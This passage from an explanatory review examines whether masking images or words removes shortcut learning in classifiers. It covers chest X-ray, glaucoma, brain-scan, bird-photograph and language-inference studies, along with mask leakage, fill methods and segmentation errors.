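The networks trained on full images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays that showed only the lungs, for all five conditions. When only the lungs were visible, cropped along their outline, the AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to or below 0.5. Sourget and colleagues see this as a sign of shortcut learning.

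Unfamiliar images may explain part of it. Sourget and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal features were for masked and full versions of the same X-ray, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed, but only 0.76 with only the lungs left. Keeping everything inside a box around the lungs raised the similarity to 0.89 and improved the AUCs considerably. The box brings back the heart and any spurious features near the lungs, but also makes the image look more like an ordinary X-ray.

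The networks trained on lungs alone reached at least 0.85 for effusion on other lungs-only images, so the cut-out lungs contained enough information to predict the label. The networks trained on full images had not learned to predict it from the lungs alone. Blacking out the background for a classifier already in use, without retraining it, could therefore make its diagnoses much worse.

### The size of the optic disc

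For glaucoma, masking at first seemed to help. When training and testing used the same masking, the AUC was 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 for the optic disc alone. It fell to 0.58 with the disc removed and to 0.44 with a box around the disc removed. The disc seemed to contain the useful information, and the rest of the photograph seemed to make classification worse.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks in the test images of only one class. For the networks trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement of the glaucoma masks raised the AUC to 1.0, and it stayed there with larger masks. These networks now gave every eye with glaucoma a higher score than every healthy eye, although nothing about the disease had changed. Networks trained with the disc removed also scored higher as the black area in the glaucoma images grew, up to a point.

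Unlike the cup-to-disc ratio, disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors, too, may still be more likely to suspect the disease in a large disc and miss it in a small one. Disc size also varies between populations, so a classifier that relies on it could do worse for groups that are rare in its training data.

An enlarged mask also lets in a ring of retina around the disc, and the networks may have responded to the ring instead of the size. Either way, a small change to the mask was enough to determine the networks' answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original AUC of 0.78 came from disc size. With a box around the disc, which removes the exact outline, the AUC was 0.64, slightly less than with the full photograph. Much of the apparent gain from masking may therefore have depended on the outline, which is one form of mask leakage.

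### Masked classifiers at new hospitals

Sourget and colleagues also tested their networks on 22,004 X-rays from the NIH and 18,000 retinal photographs from AIROGS, another glaucoma dataset. The column headings show what each network was trained on.

| External AUC | Full image | Region only, outline | Region only, box | Region removed, outline | Region removed, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
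| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Glaucoma | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Networks trained on only the lungs, cut out along their outline, did worse than networks trained on full images for four of the five chest conditions. The exception was collapsed lungs, where they scored 0.60 against 0.56, a statistically significant difference. For glaucoma, networks trained on discs alone did better than full-image networks on Chákṣu but clearly worse on AIROGS.

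The table is weaker evidence against masking than it appears, because all the external images were unmasked, and the networks trained on masked images had not been trained on any like these. It therefore shows how those networks would perform if a new hospital left out the masking step, but not how they would perform if the hospital masked its images too.

Teixeira and colleagues masked the images in both training and testing. They trained networks on the COVID-19 cases from Cohen's collection and tested them on cases from two others, then did the reverse. The best network had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.70, and the best AUC was 0.9. However, they did not run the same test on networks trained on full images, so we can't tell whether masking helped. Most of the patients without COVID-19 in both halves of the data also had images from RSNA, 1,000 of 1,156 in one half and 1,000 of 1,019 in the other.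 A network that had learned to label every RSNA image negative would have done well in both directions.

An external score is hard to interpret without such a comparison, because it also depends on the quality of the new labels. Chapagai and colleagues' unmasked DenseNet-121 had an average AUC of 0.829 on images from the NIH and 0.893 on images from Vietnam for the same ten findings. They attribute the rise to better labels, since the Vietnamese ones came from the consensus of five radiologists.

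Of these studies, one on brain scans comes closest to a fair external trial. Skull-stripping is a routine form of masking in which software hides the skull and other tissue around the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a large study that many hospitals contribute to. The external scans came from two Austrian studies, and the researchers prepared them in exactly the same way.

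| Accuracy | ADNI | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped scan | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped scan in pure black and white | 78.1% | 58.5% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on ADNI but by only 0.6 on the Austrian scans, well within the variation between training runs. The last row helps explain these results. Tinauer and colleagues turned every pixel black or white, which erased the contrast between the brain's grey and white matter and left mainly its shape, yet accuracy on ADNI barely fell. Attribution maps for the ordinary skull-stripped scans also concentrated on the edge of the brain, which stands out sharply once everything around it is black.

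Tinauer and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that skull-stripping created. But Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain, so brain size and shape are partly real signs of it. The problem may be that the software did not measure them consistently. After skull-stripping, brain volumes in the Austrian scans differed systematically from those in ADNI, whereas the full scans had similar volumes in both. A brain-volume cutoff that separates patients from healthy people in ADNI would then be wrong for the Austrian scans.

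The researchers had tuned their network on skull-stripped scans, which may have exaggerated the gain on ADNI. In the external data, the patients came from one Austrian study and the healthy people from the other, so differences between those studies could also have affected the result. Even so, masking made the ADNI test a worse guide to the classifier's accuracy in Austria, although it did not lower that accuracy. With masked scans, the ADNI test overestimated accuracy in Austria by almost nine percentage points, while with full scans it was off by about one.

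## Does masking work better for photographs, and does it carry over to text?

Masking works best on photographs of birds. Nearly everything a classifier needs to identify the species is on the bird, and most of the misleading features are in the background, so software can hide the background without removing much evidence. Useful and misleading features are harder to separate in chest X-rays, since signs of disease can lie at the edge of the lungs and features that reveal which hospital took the image can appear inside them.

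### How much the background reveals

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They removed the object from each photograph and trained networks on what was left. These networks classified roughly 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much a network uses the background when the object is also visible by pasting cut-out objects onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes, the figures were 89.9% and 75.6%. Both sets of test images had the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference must come from what the backgrounds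 showed.

Backgrounds chosen to mislead the network caused far more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched many backgrounds for one that fooled the network.

A mask also removes helpful context. One ordinary network classified about 35% of the test photographs correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. A plain mask would probably cause fewer errors, because a random background removes the helpful context and can also mislead the network.

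How much a network relies on the background also depends on the collection. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes tests of four networks on each of eight collections of farm photographs. When the networks were given only small patches that were mostly background, accuracy fell on all eight collections, but by very different amounts.

### Two hundred species on new backgrounds

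The most direct test of masking on photographs is *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023). They trained networks to recognise 200 bird species using 5,994 photographs with natural backgrounds from the CUB collection. They tested the networks on other CUB photographs and on Waterbirds, which shows the CUB birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually has only two classes, but this test kept all 200 species.

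The masks came from a segmentation network trained on the outlines supplied with CUB. Its Dice coefficient for the birds was 0.96 on CUB and 0.92 on Waterbirds.

The classifier has two parts. The backbone, *h*, turns the image *x* into a grid of features, and the head, *g*, combines them into *y*, which here is a list of scores for the 200 species. With a mask *m* that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, input masking is

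*y* = *g*(*h*(*x* · *m*)),

so the background turns black before the network processes the image. Late masking is

*y* = *g*(*h*(*x*) · *m*′),

where *m*′ is the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid. The backbone processes the whole photograph, and the software then deletes the features at background positions.

Aniraj and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, with ViT-B, a vision transformer, both pretrained on other images. They either froze the backbone and trained only the head, or fine-tuned the whole network.

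| Accuracy on Waterbirds | No mask | Late masking | Input masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 65.96% | 77.95% | 80.10% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.20% | 78.42% | 87.01% |
| ViT-B, frozen | 76.65% | 76.55% | 86.93% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.36% | 74.76% | 88.81% |

Input masking gave the best result in every row, and it usually did not lower accuracy on natural backgrounds. The fine-tuned ViT-B improved on CUB, from 89.38% to 91.37%. The exception was the frozen ConvNeXt-B, which fell from 88.00% to 85.69%, perhaps because its fixed features were poorly suited to images with large black areas.

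Both tests show the same birds, so a perfect mask would make the two tests almost identical. Without a mask, the fine-tuned ViT-B scored 21 percentage points lower on Waterbirds than on CUB. With input masking, the gap was 2.6 points, and the poorer masks on Waterbirds could explain much of that.

Fine-tuning without a mask lowered ViT-B's accuracy on Waterbirds by about eight points, while its score on CUB hardly changed. The extra training apparently made the network rely more on habitat. ConvNeXt-B improved on both tests, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect.

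Masking the test images without retraining helped less. The frozen ConvNeXt-B rose only from 65.96% to 68.51% on Waterbirds, and its accuracy on CUB fell by more than ten points. ViT-B did much better, rising to 83.00% on Waterbirds and losing less than two points on CUB.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on the two-class version of Waterbirds. Hiding the background without retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% on 1,000 test images. But accuracy on birds in their usual habitat, where the background had been helping, fell from about 98% to 89%, so average accuracy barely changed.

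### Why late masking leaves the background in

By the time late masking deletes the background features, the features on the bird already contain information from the background. A vision transformer mixes information between patches in every layer. In simplified form, the new feature at patch *i* is

*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is the information from patch *j* and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. Suppose a patch on the bird takes 70% of its weight from other bird patches and 30% from the water. Late masking multiplies *z*ᵢ by 1, because the patch is on the bird, and the 30% from the water stays in. Only the features located on the water disappear.

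A convolutional network mixes neighbouring positions instead. If each layer combines a window seven positions wide, a feature can draw on three positions to either side after one layer and thirty after ten. Masking earlier should therefore remove more of the background, and Aniraj and colleagues found that it did. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B reached 78.42% on Waterbirds with a mask after its last stage, 80.04% with a mask one stage earlier, and 87.01% with a mask on the image itself.

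The poor result for late masking in ViT-B also depends on which features the head uses. In the table, the head used both the patch features and the class token, which summarizes the image and has no position to mask. When the head used only the average of the patch features, late masking reached 84.50% and input masking 89.22%. Late masking can therefore help a good deal, though less than input masking.

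Two years later, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for outlines drawn by people. Its first network takes the whole picture as input and learns to find the parts of the object from class labels alone. A second network then classifies the image from the patches on those parts. To exclude a patch, the software adds −∞ to every attention score that involves it. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the patch's weight becomes exactly zero.

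On the 200 species in Waterbirds, this method reached 86.2%, while a late-masking method with the same part-finder reached at most 76.8%. Masks learned from human outlines did only slightly better than this method, at 88.8%. Most of the gain came from applying the mask before classification began, rather than from its sharpness. With four parts, accuracy was 86.1% with the full method, 85.7% with soft masks that only reduce the background's weight, and 76.0% without the second network.

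The gain carried over to the nine ImageNet classes. Moving objects from same-class to random backgrounds lowered the two-stage network's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 5.3 for late masking. On the ordinary photographs, the two-stage network was slightly less accurate, at 97.5% compared with 98.4% for late masking.

A mask learned by the network can include the spurious feature. In a task of telling cats from dogs, where most of the training cats were indoors, one of the eight discovered parts covered indoor objects. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

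Masking also adds little when the unmasked network is already robust. On the two-class Waterbirds task, a fine-tuned transformer without a mask had a worst-group accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 97.0% for the two-stage method. The large gains came on the task of telling 200 species apart, where the differences between birds are subtle and habitat is a useful clue.

### Replacing the background

Another approach is to keep a background in every training image but make it useless for predicting the label. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) added two kinds of altered photograph to the training data. In one kind, they kept the object and its label but filled the background with noise, shuffled pixels or pieces of other photographs. In the other, they kept the background and painted over the object, so the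 correct answer became "not this class". For these images the loss was −log(1 − *p*), the cross-entropy for a label of 0, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the original class. This loss is high if the network still answers "waterbird" after the bird has been painted over.

In a test on two-class Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds were in their usual habitat, masking raised accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat from 76.1% to 89.6%. Adding an attribution penalty, which punishes sensitivity to the background, raised it to 90.6%. Accuracy on birds in their usual habitat fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

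The fill used to cover the bird made a large difference. Using plausible scenery from a generative network raised wrong-habitat accuracy to 85.6% by itself. Shuffled pixels lowered it to 71.7%, presumably because the classifier could recognise the patch of noise and keep using the scenery around it.

Chang and colleagues noted that the outline of a removed object still reveals what it was, so on the nine ImageNet classes they removed a rectangular box instead. But even a box reveals something about the object. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified about 23% of images with the object boxed out, which they attribute to the size of the box. A network trained on objects against random backgrounds classified only about 15% correctly, close to guessing. This is one reason to replace the background rather than black it out.

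The gains were much smaller on photographs from places the network had not seen. Chang and colleagues used pictures of 15 classes of animals, taken by automatic cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest. At new locations, the AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.723 with both kinds of altered image, and to 0.740 with the best combination that included the attribution penalty. Results varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. The animals are often small in the frame, and a new location can change the light and hide part of the animal. Training with new backgrounds doesn't address those changes. Tests on pasted birds may therefore overstate how well background methods would work in the field.

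Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, made replacement easier and tested it after removing every exception from the Waterbirds training set, so that all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. The method of Chang and colleagues, with exact outlines, reached 79.1%. Swapping backgrounds between training photographs, which creates the missing exceptions, reached 92.2%.

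The swapping method needed only rough outlines of the birds in 287 photographs, drawn on a grid of patches. It still worked when the masks included some background, but accuracy dropped sharply when the masks cut off parts of the bird. Those parts would then stay in the pasted backgrounds, where they could appear behind a bird of the other class.

Large general-purpose models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on the same benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6% when they instructed it to ignore the background, and considerably lower when they didn't.

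Roder and Schweighofer chose to swap backgrounds rather than mask the input because a masked classifier needs a reliable mask, and extra computation, for every new photograph. A classifier trained on swapped backgrounds can use new photographs unmasked. Neither they nor Chang and colleagues compared replacement with a classifier that receives masked images in both training and use, so their results don't establish which is more accurate.

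### Hiding words

In text, a mask would replace chosen words with a neutral placeholder before the classifier processes the sentence. This is simple if the spurious feature is a word irrelevant to the answer, such as a hospital's name in a medical report, but harder if the misleading word also carries meaning, as it often does.

The best-studied example is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a large training collection for this task, contains sentences that crowd workers wrote to order as substitutes for naturally written ones, and these sentences have patterns of their own. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then 59% of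 the pairs with it are.

A classifier can use a word like "never" to predict a contradiction without comparing the two sentences. But if the first sentence is "The shop was open" and the second is "The shop was never open", the word "never" also creates the contradiction. It is both the spurious feature and the intended signal, so masking it would reverse the correct answer.

Other cues depend on several words at once. Classifiers tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". Masking the shared words in this example would hide the whole second sentence.

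Training on synthetic text can leave a language model reliant on surface cues. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B further on synthetic inference examples. They measured its reliance on surface cues with HANS, a test of sentence pairs in which cues such as shared words can mislead. They had expected the synthetic examples to increase this reliance, but it neither increased nor reliably decreased.

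Ravuru and Srivastava tested which cues a classifier uses. One language model proposed surface patterns, and another rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's answer shifted, it had probably been using the pattern. Nine of ten patterns affected BERT, a text network from 2018, and six affected its successor RoBERTa. Of 100 rewritten pairs that were checked, 94 still had the right label. The rewrites often removed several patterns at once, so they can exaggerate the effect of any single one.

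Correlation alone would have been a poor guide to which words to hide. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 but affected neither network. In film reviews, the words most strongly associated with the rating were words of praise and criticism, which the classifier should use.

Neither study trained a classifier on masked sentences, so there is little direct evidence on hiding words. In the closest experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the patterns that BERT had relied on. LEACE removes a feature from a network's internal representation, so it resembles late masking. BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and did not become usefully more robust. Reweighting the training pairs, combined with a simple model of the patterns, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points.

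Erasing worked better for detecting toxic comments, where a classifier may treat any mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of abuse. Erasing these mentions raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%, although retraining the last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%. A comment can mention a group without being toxic, so erasing the mention removes less of the intended signal than erasing a negation does in inference.

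## Why can a shortcut survive masking?

Input masking is enough to prevent a shortcut if four conditions hold:

- every spurious feature lies wholly outside the region of interest;
- the mask reveals nothing about the label beyond what the intended signal reveals;
- the intended signal lies wholly inside the region;
- the mask is right when doctors use the classifier, and not only in training.

Photographs of birds nearly meet all four conditions, but medical images can fail any of them. The network still has a shortcut if the region contains a spurious feature or if its outline hints at the label. If the mask cuts off part of the disease, the network has less of the intended signal to learn.

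### Cues inside the region

In the earlier example, the side marker matched the label in 95% of the X-rays and the visible sign of disease matched it in 85%. Suppose software hides the marker, but the contrast of the image, which depends on the X-ray machine, matches the label in 90% of cases, independently of the sign. Contrast then has a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, against 1.73 for the sign. When the two conflict, contrast is right 61% of the time, so the best classifier follows contrast. That classifier is right for 90% of patients at the hospitals that supplied the data. At new hospitals where contrast is unrelated to the disease, it is right for 50%, so hiding the marker has not improved accuracy there.

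Masking the marker may even have done harm. If the classifier could use all three cues and their errors were independent, the best rule would be to choose the answer that at least two cues supported. At a new hospital where the marker and the contrast were each right only half the time, this rule would still be right for 67.5% of patients. Hiding only the marker would lower that to 50%. In practice, the marker and the contrast both depend on the hospital and would often be wrong together, so hiding the marker would probably reduce accuracy by less.

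The mask would have worked if contrast had agreed with the label in only 80% of cases. Its weight would then be 1.39, and the best classifier would follow the sign. So a mask doesn't have to remove every trace of the hospital, as long as the remaining traces predict the label less well than the disease does. With real networks, such a mask may still fail, because they may rely on a weaker cue that is easier to extract.

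In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested whether real COVID-19 datasets contain cues of this kind. They looked at contrast and sharpness, which vary with the make and age of the X-ray machine, the manufacturer's image processing and the technologist's settings. They call these shortcuts "intrinsic" because a network also needs contrast and fine detail to detect the disease.

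Their tool is a "shortcut detective", a network trained to detect one spurious feature but not the disease. To make one, they took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and randomly split them in half. They changed the contrast (or, for another detective, the sharpness) of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the X-rays had any reported findings, so the network could only tell them apart by detecting the change.

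Each detective then had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group whose COVID-19 patients and other patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. On the original images, it had to fail to separate the two groups, with an AUC near 0.5, to check that it did not respond to the disease itself. After Zhang and colleagues altered the contrast or sharpness of only one group's images, it had to separate the groups perfectly. Detectives with five different network architectures passed, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56 on the original images and perfect separation on the altered ones.

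They ran the detectives on other COVID-19 datasets. They also trained two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers, one on the Henry Ford images and one on COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had put together.

| AUC on images from | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | – |
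| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia region | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (many institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A network that had never seen a case of COVID-19 could therefore pick out the COVID-19 patients in COVIDx fairly well from sharpness or contrast alone. The classifier trained on COVIDx was perfect on COVIDx and poor on the other datasets, while the Henry Ford classifier was equally good on all of them. Still, the two training sets surely differ in more than contrast and sharpness, and Zhang and colleagues did not show that the COVIDx classifier used either one.

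They conclude that the three hospital-curated datasets in the last rows are free of these shortcuts. Their own rule is that an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, so 0.45 and 0.56 would both count. But with thousands of images, even a trivial difference is significant, and both values are much closer to 0.5 than 0.84 is. A more serious limit is that each detective can detect only the property it learned, so a clean result doesn't rule out other traces of the equipment.

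The detectives also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones made by a generative model. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.05, so it ranked the synthetic image above the real one in 95% of pairs. Using synthetic X-rays to make up for a shortage of positive cases could therefore create a contrast shortcut that no mask would remove.

Zhang and colleagues used whole images, so they did not directly test a lung mask. But a machine's settings affect the lungs too. Teixeira and colleagues concluded that a strong bias from the source remained in segmented lungs, although source and disease overlapped in their data. Matching brightness and contrast across images may not remove this bias either. *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports that brain scans still carried information about the site after simple corrections of this kind. The lungs may also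 contain traces of a patient's sex or race.

### What the mask gives away

The region's outline may carry a spurious feature even if the region itself contains none. Blacking out the background draws a sharp line around the lungs, and the network can use the line's shape, size and position.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the theory of this leakage. It uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If half the patients have the disease, the label holds one bit. For a label *Y*, a mask *M* and a masked image *X*′,

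*I*(*X*′; *Y*) = *I*(*X*′; *Y* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *Y*) − *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*′).

The left side is the total information the masked image gives about the label. On the right, *I*(*X*′; *Y* | *M*) is what the image adds once the mask is known, and *I*(*M*; *Y*) is what the mask gives on its own. The subtracted term is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the background is black, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the subtracted term is zero and all of *I*(*M*; *Y*) remains.

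Suppose the segmentation software draws a large mask for 80% of the patients with the disease and 20% of the others. The mask alone carries 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, and a classifier that measured only the mask's size would be right 80% of the time, even if the lungs inside were a uniform grey.

A simple check for this is to train a network on the masks alone, white inside and black outside, and see how well it predicts the label. Rong and colleagues did so with small photographs from ten classes, using masks made from attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier. Networks given only the masks were right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for full images and 10% for guessing. One should expect much lower accuracy from lung masks, because an attribution map depends on the classifier's answer and can encode it, whereas a segmentation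 network usually has no diagnosis to encode.

An AUC near 0.5 on the masks alone means that the outline didn't help the network predict the disease. A higher AUC could come from a shortcut or from the disease itself, because some diseases change the outline. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a collapsed lung is smaller. Repeating the check with masks from another hospital helps to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment with black-and-white brain scans described earlier was close to this test, and the shapes predicted the disease much better in the American-led ADNI data than in the Austrian data. The check also doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses the outline. To find out, researchers can change the masks while keeping the same patients, as Sourget and colleagues did when they enlarged the optic disc masks of one class.

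In *An unexpected confounder*, Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) report that networks used brain shape to classify brain scans from different databases, even though it had no medical meaning for the task. They point out that nobody had considered the shape left by skull-stripping as a possible confounder. Most pipelines align the scans first, but only with an affine transformation, which shifts, turns, stretches or slants the whole brain at once. Dauchelle and colleagues instead used deformable registration, which can move each part of the contour by a different amount until all the brains have the same outline. They found that this removed the effect of brain shape. For Alzheimer's disease, the same step could erase some of the shrinkage that the classifier is meant to detect.

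Cropping is a simpler way to hide the lungs' size and position. After masking, Teixeira and colleagues cut each X-ray down to the lungs and resized the result to 300 by 300 pixels, so large and small lungs fill the same frame. But the lungs' outline remains visible, and enlarging a small region blurs it, so some trace of the original size may remain. A box of fixed size around the centre of the region would avoid the resizing but would include more background around small lungs.

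### What to put in the hidden area

An ordinary convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so masked pixels must be filled with other values, which become part of the input. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting bias.

Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained on whole photographs. With half of each image gone, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first, so loss of the object can't be the main reason. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. When the researchers left the same patches out of a vision transformer's input,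 its predictions stayed the same until far more of the image was gone, or changed to a related class.

Networks that had trained with half the patches missing were much less affected. This explains why masking a classifier already in use can do much more damage than training a new one on masked images. But retraining makes mask leakage possible, because a network trained on masked images can learn that large masks go with glaucoma. A network that has never seen a mask may mistake it for a crossword puzzle, but it has had no chance to learn that association. Leaving out patches doesn't prevent leakage, because a transformer records where each remaining patch came from, which shows roughly where the region was and how large.

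The choice of filling affects both problems.

| Filling | What remains of the hidden pixels | How easily the mask shows |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | Nothing | Very easily |
| Shuffled pixels | Overall brightness and colours | Easily, as a patch of noise |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | Less easily |
| Inpainting (plausible new pixels) | Nothing directly, though the new pixels may resemble the old | Least easily, if the result is good |

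Changing the mask's colour helps little. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring the region instead reduced the bias but did not remove it, and blurring leaves some of the masked content visible. Even when they blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell what each one showed. On an X-ray, a heavy blur might make the letter in the corner unreadable but leave a bright smudge where one hospital puts its marker.

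They did not test shuffled pixels, but shuffling keeps every pixel value, so it preserves the brightness and contrast of the hidden area. That makes it a poor choice if the shortcut is the scanner. Shuffling also leaves a recognisable patch of noise, which is probably why it did harm when Chang and colleagues used it to cover the birds in Waterbirds.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no agreed best way to erase part of an image, and suggests inpainting and blurring. Rong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for inpainting. If the mask can't be worked out from the filled-in image, the subtracted term in their equation roughly cancels what the mask reveals. Their simple version replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little random noise.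 A network they trained to find the filled-in pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, and many more with this method.

Their missing pixels were scattered across small photographs, so there were plenty of real neighbours to average. A lung mask hides most of the picture in one piece, and averaging would fill that area with a smooth blur that any network could recognise. A generative network could fill in a realistic chest around the lungs, but if it was trained on the same pooled data, it might also have learned which marker goes with which scanner's contrast, and put the marker back.

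Missingness bias also weakens some of the evidence in favour of masking. Some of the attribution maps that Teixeira and colleagues cited in favour of segmentation came from LIME, which repeatedly hides random pieces of an image to estimate how much each piece contributes to the answer. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would. They became informative after the network had trained with missing patches.

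### When the mask is wrong

The segmentation network that makes the mask can learn shortcuts of its own, although people tend to assume it won't, because tracing an organ seems to require looking at it. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found two ways in which segmentation networks learn shortcuts.

One example involves pregnancy ultrasound. Sonographers freeze a picture, then add text and calipers, the small marks that show where they measured. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline 13 anatomical structures, using a collection of 3,775 such pictures. When they painted over the annotations in the test images, the Dice coefficient fell from 0.770 to 0.709 for views of the baby's head and from 0.763 to 0.718 for the mother's cervix. The drops for the abdomen and thigh bone were smaller.

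Painting over the annotations might itself have confused the network. Better evidence comes from 110 video recordings of examinations in which the sonographer froze the picture before annotating it, so the same frame exists with and without annotations, without any editing. The network's outlines for the two versions should have been identical, but their average Dice coefficient with each other was only 0.891 for the head and 0.824 for the cervix. A network trained on pictures without annotations reached 0.984 and 0.970. These figures measure how stable the outlines are, not how accurate they are.

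If a classifier used masks like these, hiding the calipers would not remove their influence, because they would already have changed the outline, which is part of the classifier's input. Lin and colleagues did not train such a classifier, so how much this would affect a diagnosis is unknown.

Their other example is zero padding. At the edge of a picture, part of a convolutional network's window is empty, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. The network can use these zeros to detect that it is near the edge. In collections of skin photographs, the lesion is nearly always in the middle, so a U-Net trained on one of these collections learned, in effect, that pixels near the edge are never part of a lesion.

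Lin and colleagues showed this by cutting photographs into quarters, which often puts the lesion at the border. The U-Net outlined lesions less accurately farther from the centre and marked hardly any lesion at the very edge. Training on randomly chosen quarters fixed this. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping. A doctor who photographs a mole slightly off centre could therefore get a mask that cuts it in half, and the classifier would judge the irregular edge made by the mask.

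Mask errors may also depend on the disease. Severe pneumonia can make part of a lung look as white as the tissue around the lung, and a segmentation network trained mostly on healthy lungs may leave that part out of the mask. The classifier then can't see the most diseased area, but it can still use the dent in the mask's outline as a sign of disease.

Researchers usually discard the worst masks. Chapagai and colleagues kept only NIH masks with an estimated Dice coefficient of at least 0.7, and 98.8% of 21,834 X-rays passed. Where no ready-made masks existed, they required both lungs and the heart to be present, and the lungs to lie side by side and cover between 10% and 70% of the picture. Such rules catch gross failures but would pass a mask with a missing lung base. A hospital would also need another way to diagnose the 1.2% of patients whose masks fail, perhaps a classifier for unmasked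 images, which could again use the shortcuts that masking was meant to remove.

### Disease that the mask cuts off

A mask that follows the lungs closely can hide an enlarged heart or fluid. When tight masks lowered their scores, Miao and colleagues suspected that lost context was the reason. A tight mask can also hide air. When a lung collapses, air collects between the two layers of the pleura, the thin membrane around the lung, and a mask that follows the shrunken lung leaves that air out. The lung's outline still gives real, though partial, evidence of the collapse.

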